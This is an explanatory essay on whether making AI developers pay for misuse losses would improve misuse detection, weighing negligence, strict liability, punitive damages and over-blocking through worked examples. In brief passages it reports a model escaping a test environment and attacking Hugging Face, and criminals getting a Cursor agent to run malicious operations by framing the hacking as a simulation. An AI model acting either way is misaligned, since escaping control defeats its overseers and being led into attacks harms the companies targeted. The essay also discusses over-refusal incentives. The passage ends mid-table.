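# Would making AI developers pay for misuse losses lead to better misuse detection?

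## How a rule about who pays can lead to better detection

Loss allocation is the rule, in law or in a contract, that decides who finally pays for a harm. It matters most when the wrongdoer has vanished or has no money, because someone else then bears the loss. That may be the victim, an insurer, or an intermediary, meaning a firm whose service the wrongdoer used. Banks, mail providers and online platforms have long been intermediaries. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now are too, since people use AI models to write scam messages, clone voices, break into computers and make abusive images. Misuse here means a person's use of an AI model to harm others. Misuse detection covers all the means by which a provider finds and stops misuse, chiefly misuse classifiers (models that score how likely a request or an answer is to serve a harmful purpose), account monitoring and human investigation.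 One proposal for increasing misuse detection is to make developers pay for the losses that misuse causes.

A fraud at the Italian bank Fideuram shows who bears such losses now. In February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of the parent bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. According to Avico's *Truffa da 36 milioni all'ex presidente di Fideuram* (2026), the impostor described an urgent deal abroad that Intesa could not handle alone and asked for a series of transfers through Fideuram's treasury. The fraudsters also used AI to imitate the voice of a well-known business lawyer, as il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reports. Molesini believed the request and told the finance department to send the money to foreign accounts, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa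 Millions, Sources Say* (2026). About €95 million left the bank. It recovered much of this, partly through prosecutors in Milan, but €36 million was still missing in September. Because the money was the bank's own, the bank bears the loss, less anything an insurer pays, and the maker of the voice software would owe something only if the law required it.

Private victims can fare worse. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending them a bank transfer. According to *Banks Say You Authorized It* (Thoelcke, 2026), US federal rules protect people whose money a thief takes, but a bank owes nothing when the victim authorised the payment.

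A developer that hosts its own model and lets customers use it over the internet can see part of what such criminals do, because every request and answer passes through its computers. It can run a misuse classifier over both, refuse requests, store conversations, look for accounts that behave alike, and pass suspicious ones to investigators. Stored conversations can show how criminals misuse a model. In 2026 a ransomware gang named Aur0ra left a server open to the internet, where the security company Gambit found 28 chat sessions between the gang's hackers and an agent of Cursor, an AI coding assistant that SpaceX owns. Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026) describes how the hackers got the agent to carry out hundreds of malicious operations by pretending that the hacking was part of a simulation. Developers can also remove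 criminals' access. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI banned accounts and blocked new registrations that it linked to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia. But the developer does not see the phone call to the victim or the bank transfer, and the bank does not see the conversation with the model. A developer that publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download and run (open weights) sees neither the conversation nor the transfer.

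### Liability rules

Under strict liability, a firm pays for a harm whether or not it was careless. Employers are liable in this way for wrongs that their employees commit within the scope of their employment, as if the employers had committed them (Kraakman 1998, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*). The comparison with AI is loose, because developers don't direct their customers' work as employers direct their employees' work.

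Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if its failure to take reasonable care caused it. The best-known test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, times the size of the loss, L. Suppose a developer skips a $1 million check that would have removed a 5 per cent chance of a $40 million fraud. P times L is $2 million, so the developer was negligent. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in a survey of the economics of liability, interpret the test as a marginal one, which compares the cost of a little more care with the harm that the extra care would prevent.

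Immunity means that the firm does not pay even if it was careless. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, for example, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) argues that choosing immunity is as much a decision as choosing any other rule. If the victim of a car accident bears the loss, it is because the state has given the driver who caused it an entitlement to be free of liability, and the state would step in if the victim's friends tried to take compensation by force.

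A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions. *The Economics of Retail Payments Security* (Hayashi, Moore and Sullivan, 2015) gives an example from payment fraud. Banks and shops could protect themselves better if they shared detailed data about attacks, but sharing may breach privacy rules. A regulator can list the conditions under which sharing does not count as a breach. A firm can read these conditions in advance, whereas under a negligence rule it may learn only in court whether its care was reasonable.

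### The least-cost avoider and the gatekeeper

Economists of law usually compare rules about who pays by adding the cost of the harm to the cost of preventing it. If everyone could bargain for free, the choice of rule would not affect this sum, because a potential victim who stood to lose more than a precaution cost would pay the other side to take it. Calabresi and Melamed treat free bargaining as a useful starting point, like a physicist's assumption of no friction, but add that nobody believes it holds in real life. Fideuram, for example, could hardly have negotiated beforehand with every firm whose software might be used to imitate a lawyer.

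Because bargaining is costly, it matters who the law makes bear the loss at the start. Calabresi and Melamed would choose the party that "can most cheaply avoid" it, the least-cost avoider. If nobody knows who that is, they would choose the party that can most easily correct a misplaced loss by paying the least-cost avoider to act. The least-cost avoider may be the injurer, the victim or a third party, as Schäfer and Schönenberger note, so a firm that did nothing wrong can end up bearing the loss. Calabresi and Hirschoff later based a test for strict liability on this idea and preferred it to Learned Hand's test.

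The idea is hard to apply. Molesini could have telephoned Messina on a known number with almost no effort. The treasury could have held the transfers for a day. The maker of the voice software could perhaps have required proof that the lawyer had agreed to the voice copy. The phone call was surely the easiest way to stop this one fraud, but it depended on someone the criminals had already deceived, while a check in the software would have worked against every customer who tried the same thing. The least-cost avoider of a single fraud may therefore differ from the least-cost avoider of that kind of fraud in general. Sometimes there is no single avoider. Hayashi and colleagues describe payment security as a jointly produced good whose strength depends on the combined efforts of banks, shops, card networks and cardholders.

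The gatekeeper is a narrower idea. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) covers people who are neither the main perpetrators of misconduct nor its main beneficiaries but might still prevent it, such as a fraudulent company's accountants and lawyers. Gatekeeper liability, in this account, is liability for private parties "who are able to disrupt misconduct" by withholding their cooperation. A gatekeeper's main hold over a wrongdoer is refusal of service, much as an employer's main hold over a careless employee is the threat of dismissal. In the later survey, Kraakman writes that the gatekeeper needs money and expertise for this to work. Against deliberate wrongdoing, success also depends heavily on how easily the wrongdoer can replace an honest gatekeeper with a more obliging one. An AI developer that can close an account is a gatekeeper in this sense, whether or not it is also the least-cost avoider.

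### A model of detection spending

Moore and Anderson (2011) write in *Economics and Internet Security* that security systems often fail because the organisations that defend them do not bear the full costs of failure. For instance, a computer that criminals have taken over usually harms other machines more than its owner's, so owners spend too little on protection. They conclude that the law must assign liability to parties that can fix the problem.

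A small model, adapted from the standard one in Schäfer and Schönenberger's survey, shows how much this can matter. A developer spends x million dollars a year on detection. Misuse of its model then causes losses of L(x) million, which fall as x rises, and the developer has to pay a share s of them. It chooses x so as to minimise its own bill:

x + s·L(x)

The total cost to society is x + L(x), because others bear the part of the loss that the developer doesn't pay. The developer's cost equals society's only when s is 1.

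Suppose misuse causes losses of L(x) = 100·e^(−0.05x) million a year when the developer spends x million on detection. Without detection, losses are 100 million a year, and each further million of spending removes about 5 per cent of the remaining loss. The first million prevents almost 5 million of losses and the twentieth a little under 2 million. A developer that pays a share s of the losses stops where one more million would save it just one million, which happens when 5s·e^(−0.05x) = 1, or x = 20·ln(5s).

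| Developer's share of the loss, s | Detection spending (millions) | Loss that remains (millions) | Total cost to society (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 20 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 40 | 58 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A developer that must pay half the loss spends a little over half as much on detection as one that must pay all of it, and twice as much loss remains. A developer that must pay a fifth spends nothing, because the first million spent would prevent almost 5 million of losses but save the developer slightly less than 1 million. Below about a fifth, changing the share has no effect on detection, so a law that raised it from nothing to 15 per cent would bring victims some compensation but prevent no misuse. The figures are invented, and a different curve would put this threshold elsewhere. The model also leaves out other reasons a developer may have to look for misuse, such as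 its reputation with customers.

Schäfer and Schönenberger prove the general result for what they call strict division of losses. A party that always pays a fixed fraction of a loss gets only that fraction of the benefit of its care, so it takes too little care. Splitting a loss evenly between a bank and a developer would therefore give both too weak an incentive. Even without a rule that divides losses, an injurer may pay less than the full loss because it is anonymous or too poor to pay, because the victims have insurance, or because the harm is so widely spread that no victim finds it worth suing. Courts can make up for this by multiplying damages. If only half the victims sue, double damages restore the full incentive, and in the example spending returns to 32 million.

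Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for losses only if it took less than reasonable care. Suppose courts set reasonable care at 32 million of spending on detection. A developer that spent less would face total costs of at least 52 million if it had to pay for all the losses, or 38 million if it expected to pay for half (18 million for detection and 20 million in damages). Complying is cheaper in both cases, and remains so unless the developer expects to pay less than about 37 per cent of the losses. Liability therefore need not match the harm, as long as it is large enough to make compliance cheaper. But the court has to know the right amount of care. If it required only 10 million, the developer would spend 10 million and losses of 61 million would remain. If it required more than 52 million, the developer would do better to spend 32 million and pay the damages.

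The choice between the two rules also affects whether a firm offers a product at all. Schäfer and Schönenberger imagine an activity worth 100 to the firm, with precautions that cost 80 and harm of 30 that happens despite them. Under negligence, a firm that takes these precautions does not pay for the harm, so it gains 20 and goes ahead, although society loses 10 overall. Under strict liability, the firm would also have to pay the 30, so it would give up the activity.

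### What the model assumes

The model assumes that someone can measure the losses. Scam victims report a record $15.9 billion in losses, while estimates exceed $500 billion a year, according to Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026). The gap is wide even if the larger figure covers more countries. Moore and Anderson found errors in both directions. Companies keep quiet about break-ins to protect their reputations, and people in the security business have reason to exaggerate. In 2009, AT&T's chief security officer told the US Congress that cyber-criminals made over $1 trillion a year, more than the size of the whole information technology industry.

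A second assumption is that a court or regulator can trace a loss to the developer whose model the criminal used. If it can trace only one loss in five, s is 0.2 however strict the law is. The share may also depend on the developer's own conduct. Kraakman reports an argument by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen that strict liability can discourage a firm from monitoring, because what the firm discovers may become evidence against it. If, in the worked example, a developer that keeps no records pays for a fifth of the losses and one that keeps good records pays for all of them, the first has a bill of 20 million and the second a bill of 52 million. The developer is then better off keeping no records.

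The developer must also be able to pay. A $100 million judgment deters a firm with $30 million in assets no more than a $30 million judgment would. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay or is out of the courts' reach. Most of the criminals are judgment-proof, which is why people consider making the developer pay instead.

For liability to work, more spending must also improve detection. If a developer's classifiers already caught everything that present methods can catch, the curve L(x) would be flat, and liability would move money from developers to victims without preventing anything. The developer also needs to know roughly what the curve looks like. Moore and Anderson describe a model by Rainer Böhme and Moore in which a defender faces many possible attacks and doesn't know which is cheapest for the attacker. The defender may sensibly protect little at first, wait for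 an attack, and then repair whatever failed. It therefore spends too little at the start, even though it bears the whole loss. The cost of detection also includes false positives, meaning legitimate uses that a classifier wrongly flags as misuse. A stricter classifier produces more of them, and customers bear part of that cost.

Finally, wrongdoers must have nowhere else to go. Moore and Anderson report that criminals who put up fake bank websites and send spam concentrate on the most careless internet providers, and move on when a provider cleans up or shuts down. Economists call this displacement. If it happens with AI, L(x) may fall for the developer that pays while society's total losses hardly change.

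*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), a paper on corporate wrongdoing, states that the case for holding gatekeepers liable depends on "numerous complex conditions". Disagreement over making AI developers pay is mostly about how far those conditions hold for AI misuse.

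## The case for making developers pay

Supporters of developer liability think that AI misuse meets these conditions well enough, or that a well-designed law could make it meet them. The American law professor Gabriel Weil has made the fullest case, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He starts from the idea of a negative externality, a cost that an activity puts on people who have no part in it. Developers and their customers benefit from a more capable model, while outsiders bear much of the risk, including the risk that terrorists use the model to build a biological weapon. The textbook remedy is to charge whoever creates the cost. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because economists can estimate the damage from an extra tonne, but nobody can make a similar estimate for a developer's decision to release a model. However, Weil expects victims to trace harm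 to a particular AI system more easily than they could trace a flood to a particular power station. He would therefore charge developers after the harm happens, through tort law, under which people sue for injuries outside any contract.

### Why charge the developer

Customers who dislike a product can stop paying for it. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) points out that most victims of misuse have no such leverage over the developer. A bank that loses money to a cloned voice, for example, has no subscription to cancel, and it cannot read the criminal's requests or alter the model. A developer that hosts its own model can do both, and a single change to the model protects everyone its customers might attack. The developer can also spread the cost of misuse among its customers. If misuse of a model caused $200 million of losses a year and 50 million people paid to use it, charging each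 of them an extra $4 a year would cover the losses, whereas a single victim may lose a lifetime's savings.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary product liability. In one example, an aircraft had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels, and were blamed for it, until a small rubber wheel on the gear lever solved the problem. Wentworth argues that if enough people use a product, some are certain to make mistakes or use it for harm. Warnings will not change that, so only the maker can reduce the total harm, by changing the design. Like Calabresi and Melamed, Wentworth would put the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, and thinks this is usually the maker.

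Under this kind of liability, unlike a ban, products worth more than the harm they cause would stay on the market. A railway that has to pay farmers for crops burned by sparks from its steam trains will keep running if the trains are worth more than the crops. Wentworth expects the same of software. If Adobe had to pay for the harm done by driving licences forged with Photoshop, the program would cost a little more and would probably include code to recognise a licence. AI developers that had to pay for deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) might at first just raise their prices. Later they would have reason to license celebrities' faces, block the worst users and make their models harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards). Wentworth also cites workers' compensation, which makes employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. After it was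 introduced, employers fitted safety devices to machines and pressed workers to use them, and accident rates fell.

This argument is weakest where it moves from careless users to malicious ones. Pilots don't try to defeat a rubber wheel, but criminals look for ways around a safeguard, and car insurers that pay for a driver's mistakes don't pay for damage the driver does on purpose. Wentworth replied to such objections by suggesting that the maker should still pay for all the damage but could then sue the wrongdoer to recover the cost. A gunman can do far more damage than he could ever pay for, so the seller of the gun would still bear most of the cost and would have a reason to find out who its customers are. The right to sue makes the proposal easier to defend as fair, but it changes little for AI developers in practice, because most of the criminals are judgment-proof and the developer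 would recover almost nothing. The argument also leaves open the empirical question of whether the developer's extra spending would stop criminals who adapt.

### Who has to know which safeguard works

A government could instead tell developers which safeguards to install, but to write a good rule it would have to know what works. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil calls this the key difference between regulation and liability. Under liability, the government doesn't need to know what works, because developers, who have most of the expertise, have to find out. Suppose a regulator requires a classifier on every request, and it later turns out that looking for linked accounts catches more fraud. A developer that only has to obey the rule has no reason to change. A developer that has to pay for the fraud will keep looking for better methods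 as long as another dollar spent on detection saves more than a dollar in damages.

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung say they would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. They point out that lawsuits take years, and that someone whose bank password a criminal has stolen may never learn that AI was involved. But they accept that strict liability gives developers an especially clear reason to do more than regulations require. Weil replied to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He would accept some regulation, provided that obeying it did not protect a developer from lawsuits.

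Weil also sees an advantage in liability when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Costly regulation needs political agreement before any harm has occurred. Under liability, a developer that thinks misuse of its model will be rare can release it and expect to pay little. If the developer is overconfident, it will spend too little on detection. This is one reason Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, with cover that rises as models gain potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not release its model.

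### Why supporters prefer strict liability to negligence

Under existing American law, a negligent developer may already have to pay for misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a model without reasonably effective safeguards, and a criminal who uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Strict liability makes a difference when the developer had the usual safeguards and the criminal got past them.

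A court judging negligence can consider only the precautions it can assess. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm that may keep an old crane because nobody could easily prove in court that it needed a new one. If the firm pays for every accident, it will replace the crane whenever that costs less than the accidents. Much of misuse detection is also hard for a court to assess. A court can establish whether a developer had a misuse classifier, but would struggle to judge whether the developer set its threshold well, hired enough investigators or acted quickly on what they found. Under strict liability, Shavell writes, the court needs to know only how large the harm was. However, Shavell sets aside the question of who caused the harm, which may be the hardest question in a misuse case.

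A negligence rule also gives developers little reason to do better than their competitors. When a driver hits a pedestrian, Weil observes, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver could have used a lighter car. Weil expects them to ask AI developers only whether they followed established safety practices. A company that invented a better classifier would then pay for the research but gain no legal protection, because following established practices already shielded it from liability. Weil adds in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that courts rarely compare a risky version of an activity with a safer one. For example, they would probably not ask whether a company should have offered voice cloning only to customers who had proved their identity, although that decision might matter more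 than any classifier.

Some precautions look good in court but prevent no harm. Wentworth gives the example of a doctor who orders needless tests to ward off malpractice suits. Under a negligence rule, an AI developer might refuse harmless requests to look careful. Under strict liability, those refusals would not reduce what it owes.

A negligence rule may even discourage developers from studying their models' dangers, as a commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* (July 2026) argues. A company that released a model despite evidence of a danger looks more careless than one that had no evidence. This is compatible with Jennifer Arlen's argument that strict liability discourages monitoring, because the two arguments concern different evidence. Strict liability does not depend on fault, so a developer can safely keep a study of how criminals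 might misuse its model, but chat logs that connect a customer to a theft can still cost it money.

Strict liability can still hold victims responsible for their own carelessness. Shavell assumes that injurers have a defence when victims failed to take reasonable care, so Fideuram might recover less because nobody telephoned Messina. Weil would consider the victim's conduct even when the victim was careful, and would compare how much injurer and victim each contributed to the harm. Any reduction in what the victim recovers leaves the developer with a smaller share of the loss, and so with less reason to spend on detection.

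### Harms too large to pay for

Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. A cyberattack or an engineered disease could cost far more, and the developer would be unable to pay the excess. Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts add to the compensation for a victim's actual loss, normally to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would use them in cases small enough for the developer to pay, to charge it for having risked a much larger disaster.

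In Weil's own example, an AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial, and a hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected cost of that chance is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million on top of compensation. When a court expects several small cases to arise from the same risk, it has to divide the charge among them:

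punitive damages per case = (chance of disaster × loss nobody could pay) ÷ expected number of small cases

Suppose a developer releases a model with weak safeguards against hacking. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that criminals will use it for an attack that costs $510 billion, of which the developer and its insurers could pay $10 billion. The expected unpaid loss is 1/1,000 of the remaining $500 billion, or $500 million. The same weakness also leads, on average, to five small attacks that cost $20 million each and end in judgments against the developer. The court would spread the $500 million across these judgments, adding $100 million to each. The developer would then pay $120 million for each small attack, or six times the harm.

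Without the punitive damages, the developer would expect to pay $110 million: $100 million for the small attacks, plus one-thousandth of $10 billion for the large one. That is 18 per cent of the total expected harm of $610 million. In the earlier example of detection spending, a developer with a share this small spent nothing. The punitive damages raise its expected bill to the full $610 million.

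These sums depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the right addition would be $10 million per case. If only one of the five small attacks led to a judgment, the damages in that case would have to include the whole $500 million. Weil accepts that the estimates are difficult, but replies that any policy on AI risk relies on such estimates, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. Juries can also be wrong in individual cases without weakening the incentive, as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay.

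The extra charge would apply only to some misuse, and Weil would make it largest where the measures that prevent a small harm also reduce the chance of a large one. A break-in at a company would qualify if the same safeguard would stop an attack on a power grid. A romance scam probably would not, so developers would pay only ordinary compensation for most fraud. Weil concedes that the cheapest ways to avoid small harms may do little to prevent catastrophes, and that the method works badly if small warning cases are unlikely. American courts are also reluctant to award many times the ordinary compensation. Weil believes state courts can change their rules, but looks to legislatures to act sooner.

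Wentworth opposes punitive damages because they can force a firm to give up a product that does more good than harm, but allows a possible exception where few victims sue. That exception brings Wentworth closer to Weil, who uses much the same reasoning to argue for setting the charge so that the developer's average bill matches the harm it risks. For catastrophes, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) instead proposes making AI firms collectively liable for the damage, so that they have a reason to watch one another.

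### Benefits to people who do not pay

Critics often object that strict liability discourages useful activities. Shavell replies that if a firm cuts back because it has to pay for the harm it does, the lost activity was not worth its full cost. This reply is incomplete if the activity also benefits outsiders whom the firm cannot charge. Shavell imagines a blasting firm that causes $5,000 of harm on each job and $1,000 of benefit to outsiders. Its price should rise by the difference, $4,000. Under strict liability the price rises by $5,000, so customers order too few jobs. Under negligence a careful firm does not raise its price at all, so customers order too many. Adding a subsidy of $1,000 per job to strict liability produces the right price.

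Weil applies the same reasoning to AI. Congress already spends billions on AI subsidies, and excusing developers from paying for harm would add to them in a poorly targeted way, since the developers whose models did the most harm would gain the most. However, Shavell's solution requires somebody to pay a subsidy in proportion to use. A research grant would not work, because it leaves the cost of serving one more customer unchanged. Shavell acknowledges that without a subsidy, the better rule depends on how large the external harms and benefits are.

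### The revival of strict liability in 2026

These ideas reached a wider public in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI said that an unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that provides infrastructure for AI. Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute soon disclosed similar behaviour by models in tests. The Economist's *Should AI labs … be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?* (August 2026) reported Weil's proposal to make developers liable for such harm in the way that keepers of wild animals are. In October Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026) reported that strict liability was "gaining a lot of traction". Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI with dynamite and nuclear waste, which remain dangerous however careful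 the handler is. In November Desai's *'Strict liability'* argued that the rule would move risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit.

The incidents behind this revival were not misuse, because no criminal used the AI to cause the harm. Someone who accepts strict liability for a company's own experiments may still reject it for a stranger's crimes. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design applies only if no user intended or could have foreseen the harm, so it excludes deliberate misuse. But in the autumn, several US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, saying it would give companies more incentive to combat cyberattacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

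American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026). Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both highly dangerous and uncommon. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that only a few firms develop the most advanced models, so the work might count as uncommon. But Shavell says even a single gas company's work can count as common because its pipes run everywhere, and a court might see a popular chatbot the same way. Shavell considers it a mistake to require that an activity be uncommon, because this exempts the dangerous activities that cause accidents most often, and found no other country with this requirement.

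### What supporters still have to show

A statute could remove that obstacle, but it would improve detection only if developers now neglect useful measures because other people bear the losses. Theory cannot establish that they do, though the history of card fraud offers some evidence. Supporters also have to show that victims can prove which model a criminal used, and can do so often enough that developers would expect to pay substantial sums.

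Even then, liability gives developers little reason to help one another. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that liability alone is not an effective tool for providing public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Information about criminals is partly a public good. A developer that discovers a fraud ring saves money by closing the ring's accounts, but also warning its rivals prevents losses that it would never have had to pay for.

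## The cases for shielding developers and for charging only careless ones

Opponents of strict liability for misuse fall into two groups. Technology investors and some AI researchers would hold the criminal responsible, or the company that built a harmful product on a model, but usually not the model's developer. Several legal scholars would also make the developer pay, but only if its carelessness led to the harm.

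### The general-purpose tool

Much of the industry's case dates from the debate over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it. In TIME that year, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that liability would put the motor's maker in an impossible position, because it cannot guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. Ng would regulate finished AI products rather than the models inside them. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Jeremy Howard, 2024) compares a model to a word processor, a calculator and a web browser, whose developers cannot ensure harmless use either.

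a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* turns this idea into a legal rule. The firm, which invests in technology start-ups, wants courts to presume that users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce. A victim could overcome the presumption if the developer was clearly responsible, for example because it designed the product for wrongdoing. A company that built a voice cloner to defeat banks' security checks would have to pay, but the maker of an ordinary voice cloner that a fraudster abused normally would not. a16z would also give enforcement agencies more money and technical staff to catch the fraudsters.

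The guide accepts the least-cost-avoider argument's premise that developers are better placed than users to make a model safer, but objects that many of the changes would be too broad. For example, an application might refuse to produce illegal material by default but sometimes produce it after repeated manipulation. To bring the risk close to zero, the provider might have to refuse whole subjects, restrict how people can phrase requests or give vaguer answers, and all its honest customers would get a worse product.

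Supporters of liability can reply that a hosted model is unlike a motor or a pencil because its developer processes every request and can refuse it. The distinction between motor maker and blender maker also doesn't apply when one company makes both. OpenAI develops models and runs ChatGPT, so by Ng's reasoning a law could hold it responsible for ChatGPT. Developers can also be liable without having to guarantee safety, just as airlines pay for crashes even though they cannot guarantee that no plane will crash.

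Pursuing only the criminal also leaves most victims with nothing, since most criminals have no assets a court can collect. Under a16z's proposal, each defendant would pay only in proportion to its own fault. If a court put 90 per cent of the blame for a $1 million fraud on a penniless criminal, the victim could recover at most $100,000 from the developer. In the earlier example, a developer that paid a tenth of the losses spent nothing on detection.

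### Harm that would have happened anyway

People committed fraud and forgery long before AI, so a developer should arguably pay only for the harm that its model added. Suppose a gang uses AI to commit 130 frauds of $1,000 each and would have committed 100 without it. The model added $30,000 of harm, but a developer that had to pay for all the frauds would owe $130,000.

Ordinary rules of proof can produce the opposite error. The legal scholar Bryan Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that victims must show a more than 50 per cent chance that they would have escaped injury but for the defendant's conduct. Each victim of the gang has only a 23 per cent chance of being one of the extra 30. If nobody can tell which frauds were the extra ones, every victim loses in court and the developer pays nothing. Making the developer pay each victim 23 per cent of the loss would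 produce the right total, but would need a different rule of proof.

This objection is much weaker when the criminal could have done little without the model. If a novice uses AI to break into a hospital's computers and had no other way to do it, none of the loss would have happened without the AI.

Full compensation may also make potential victims less careful. For example, an insurer that knew an AI company would pay for forged medical reports might stop checking whether reports were genuine. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled a market in which attackers, defenders and ordinary businesses all buy the same AI service. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), compensation in this model weakens defence and raises attackers' profits. If the service in the model has a single provider and is worth offering, that provider can justifiably be made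 to pay part of the loss but never all of it, at least when access to cybersecurity is fixed. Supporters would answer that courts can reduce the damages paid to careless victims. That would help, but courts would then have to judge how careful the victim was, much as they would have to judge the developer's care without strict liability.

### Who can afford the lawyers

Howard predicted that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could create them. a16z warns of a "liability cartel", in which a few rich companies survive many lawsuits and start-ups stay out of the market. The firm has money at stake here, but many start-ups have no in-house lawyer, and defending against a weak claim can cost them a lot.

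Legislators can exempt small developers. They added thresholds of $10 million and $100 million to SB 1047 for this purpose, and Ng accepted that the thresholds made the bill less bad. An exemption would do little harm if small companies' models were of little use to criminals. Otherwise, the exempt companies might attract criminals whom larger companies had turned away.

The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* argues more generally that if liability makes a developer decide not to release a model, the developer itself must believe the risk of catastrophe is too high. This is true only if the developer collects all the benefits of a release. If most of them go to other people, liability could stop a release that was worth the risk.

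SB 1047 was a negligence bill, so Ng's and Howard's arguments, if they are right, count against charging even careless developers. Dean Ball, another critic of the bill, has looked for a compromise. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball wrote that defending the absence of liability was the riskiest course for the industry, because judges could impose strict liability without any new law. Ball (2025) then proposed a safe harbour in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that chose to join, and certification would protect those developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball has since given the courts a larger role in a draft law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency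 and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), which aims to reinforce the common law, the rules made by judges, as a means of holding AI companies accountable.

Ball also suggested that developers and business customers could divide risks by contract. A reader replied that the harder question is what a careless developer owes an injured person who has no contract with it. Most victims of misuse have no such contract.

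### Charging only careless developers

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should never pay for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". But he also thinks strict liability would charge them for too much. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a complete beginner learns to hack and empties a cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a model makes mass emailing so easy that someone spreading malware reaches many more computers. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases, although it only offered a useful service. Ramakrishnan believes virtually every court would reject that result.

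Better detection would do little in the first example, because the lessons look like anyone else's and the theft happens later, where the developer can't see it. A developer that had to pay for such thefts could reduce what it owed mainly by teaching less.

The main argument against strict liability here is that the developer, like the firm in Shavell's blasting example, would bear all the costs of its activity but collect only some of the benefits. The programming tutor's other pupils may write software that helps thousands of people, none of whom pay the tutor's developer. Ramakrishnan expects such benefits to be especially large for AI models because, like computers and the internet, they have so many uses. This variety also makes misuse harder to foresee and insure against. Courts have cited similar doubts about insurance when refusing to hold makers of sound components liable for defects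 in other companies' finished products.

### An example of over-blocking

Suppose a developer earns $1 from answering a request, other people gain $49 from the answer, and misuse of it would cost a victim $10,000. If p is the chance of misuse, a developer that must pay for the whole loss will answer only when

p × $10,000 < $1, or p < 0.01%

Society as a whole gains $50 from the answer, so it is better off if the developer answers whenever

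p × $10,000 < $50, or p < 0.5%

The developer will therefore over-block, refusing every request with a risk between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent even though answering would do more good than harm. A developer with no liability makes the opposite mistake and answers even when the risk is above 0.5 per cent, unless it has some other reason to refuse.

Supporters of strict liability have two good replies. The first is that the developer can raise its price. If customers receive $29 of the $49, the developer could charge them up to $30 for an answer, and would then refuse only when the risk exceeded 0.3 per cent. This works less well with flat subscriptions, and the developer still cannot charge the outsiders who receive the other $20.

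The other reply is that liability gives the developer a reason to distinguish between requests. Suppose it receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 will lead to misuse, and cannot tell which. At an average risk of 0.1 per cent, a fully liable developer would refuse them all. A better misuse classifier could pick out 5,000 requests that include 95 of the 100 misuses. The developer could refuse those and answer the rest, earning $95,000 and paying $50,000 for the five misuses that got through. It would therefore spend up to $45,000 on the classifier, whereas a developer with no liability would have no financial reason to buy it.

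| Rule | Cost of the classifier | What the developer does | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Any | Answers everything | $4 million |
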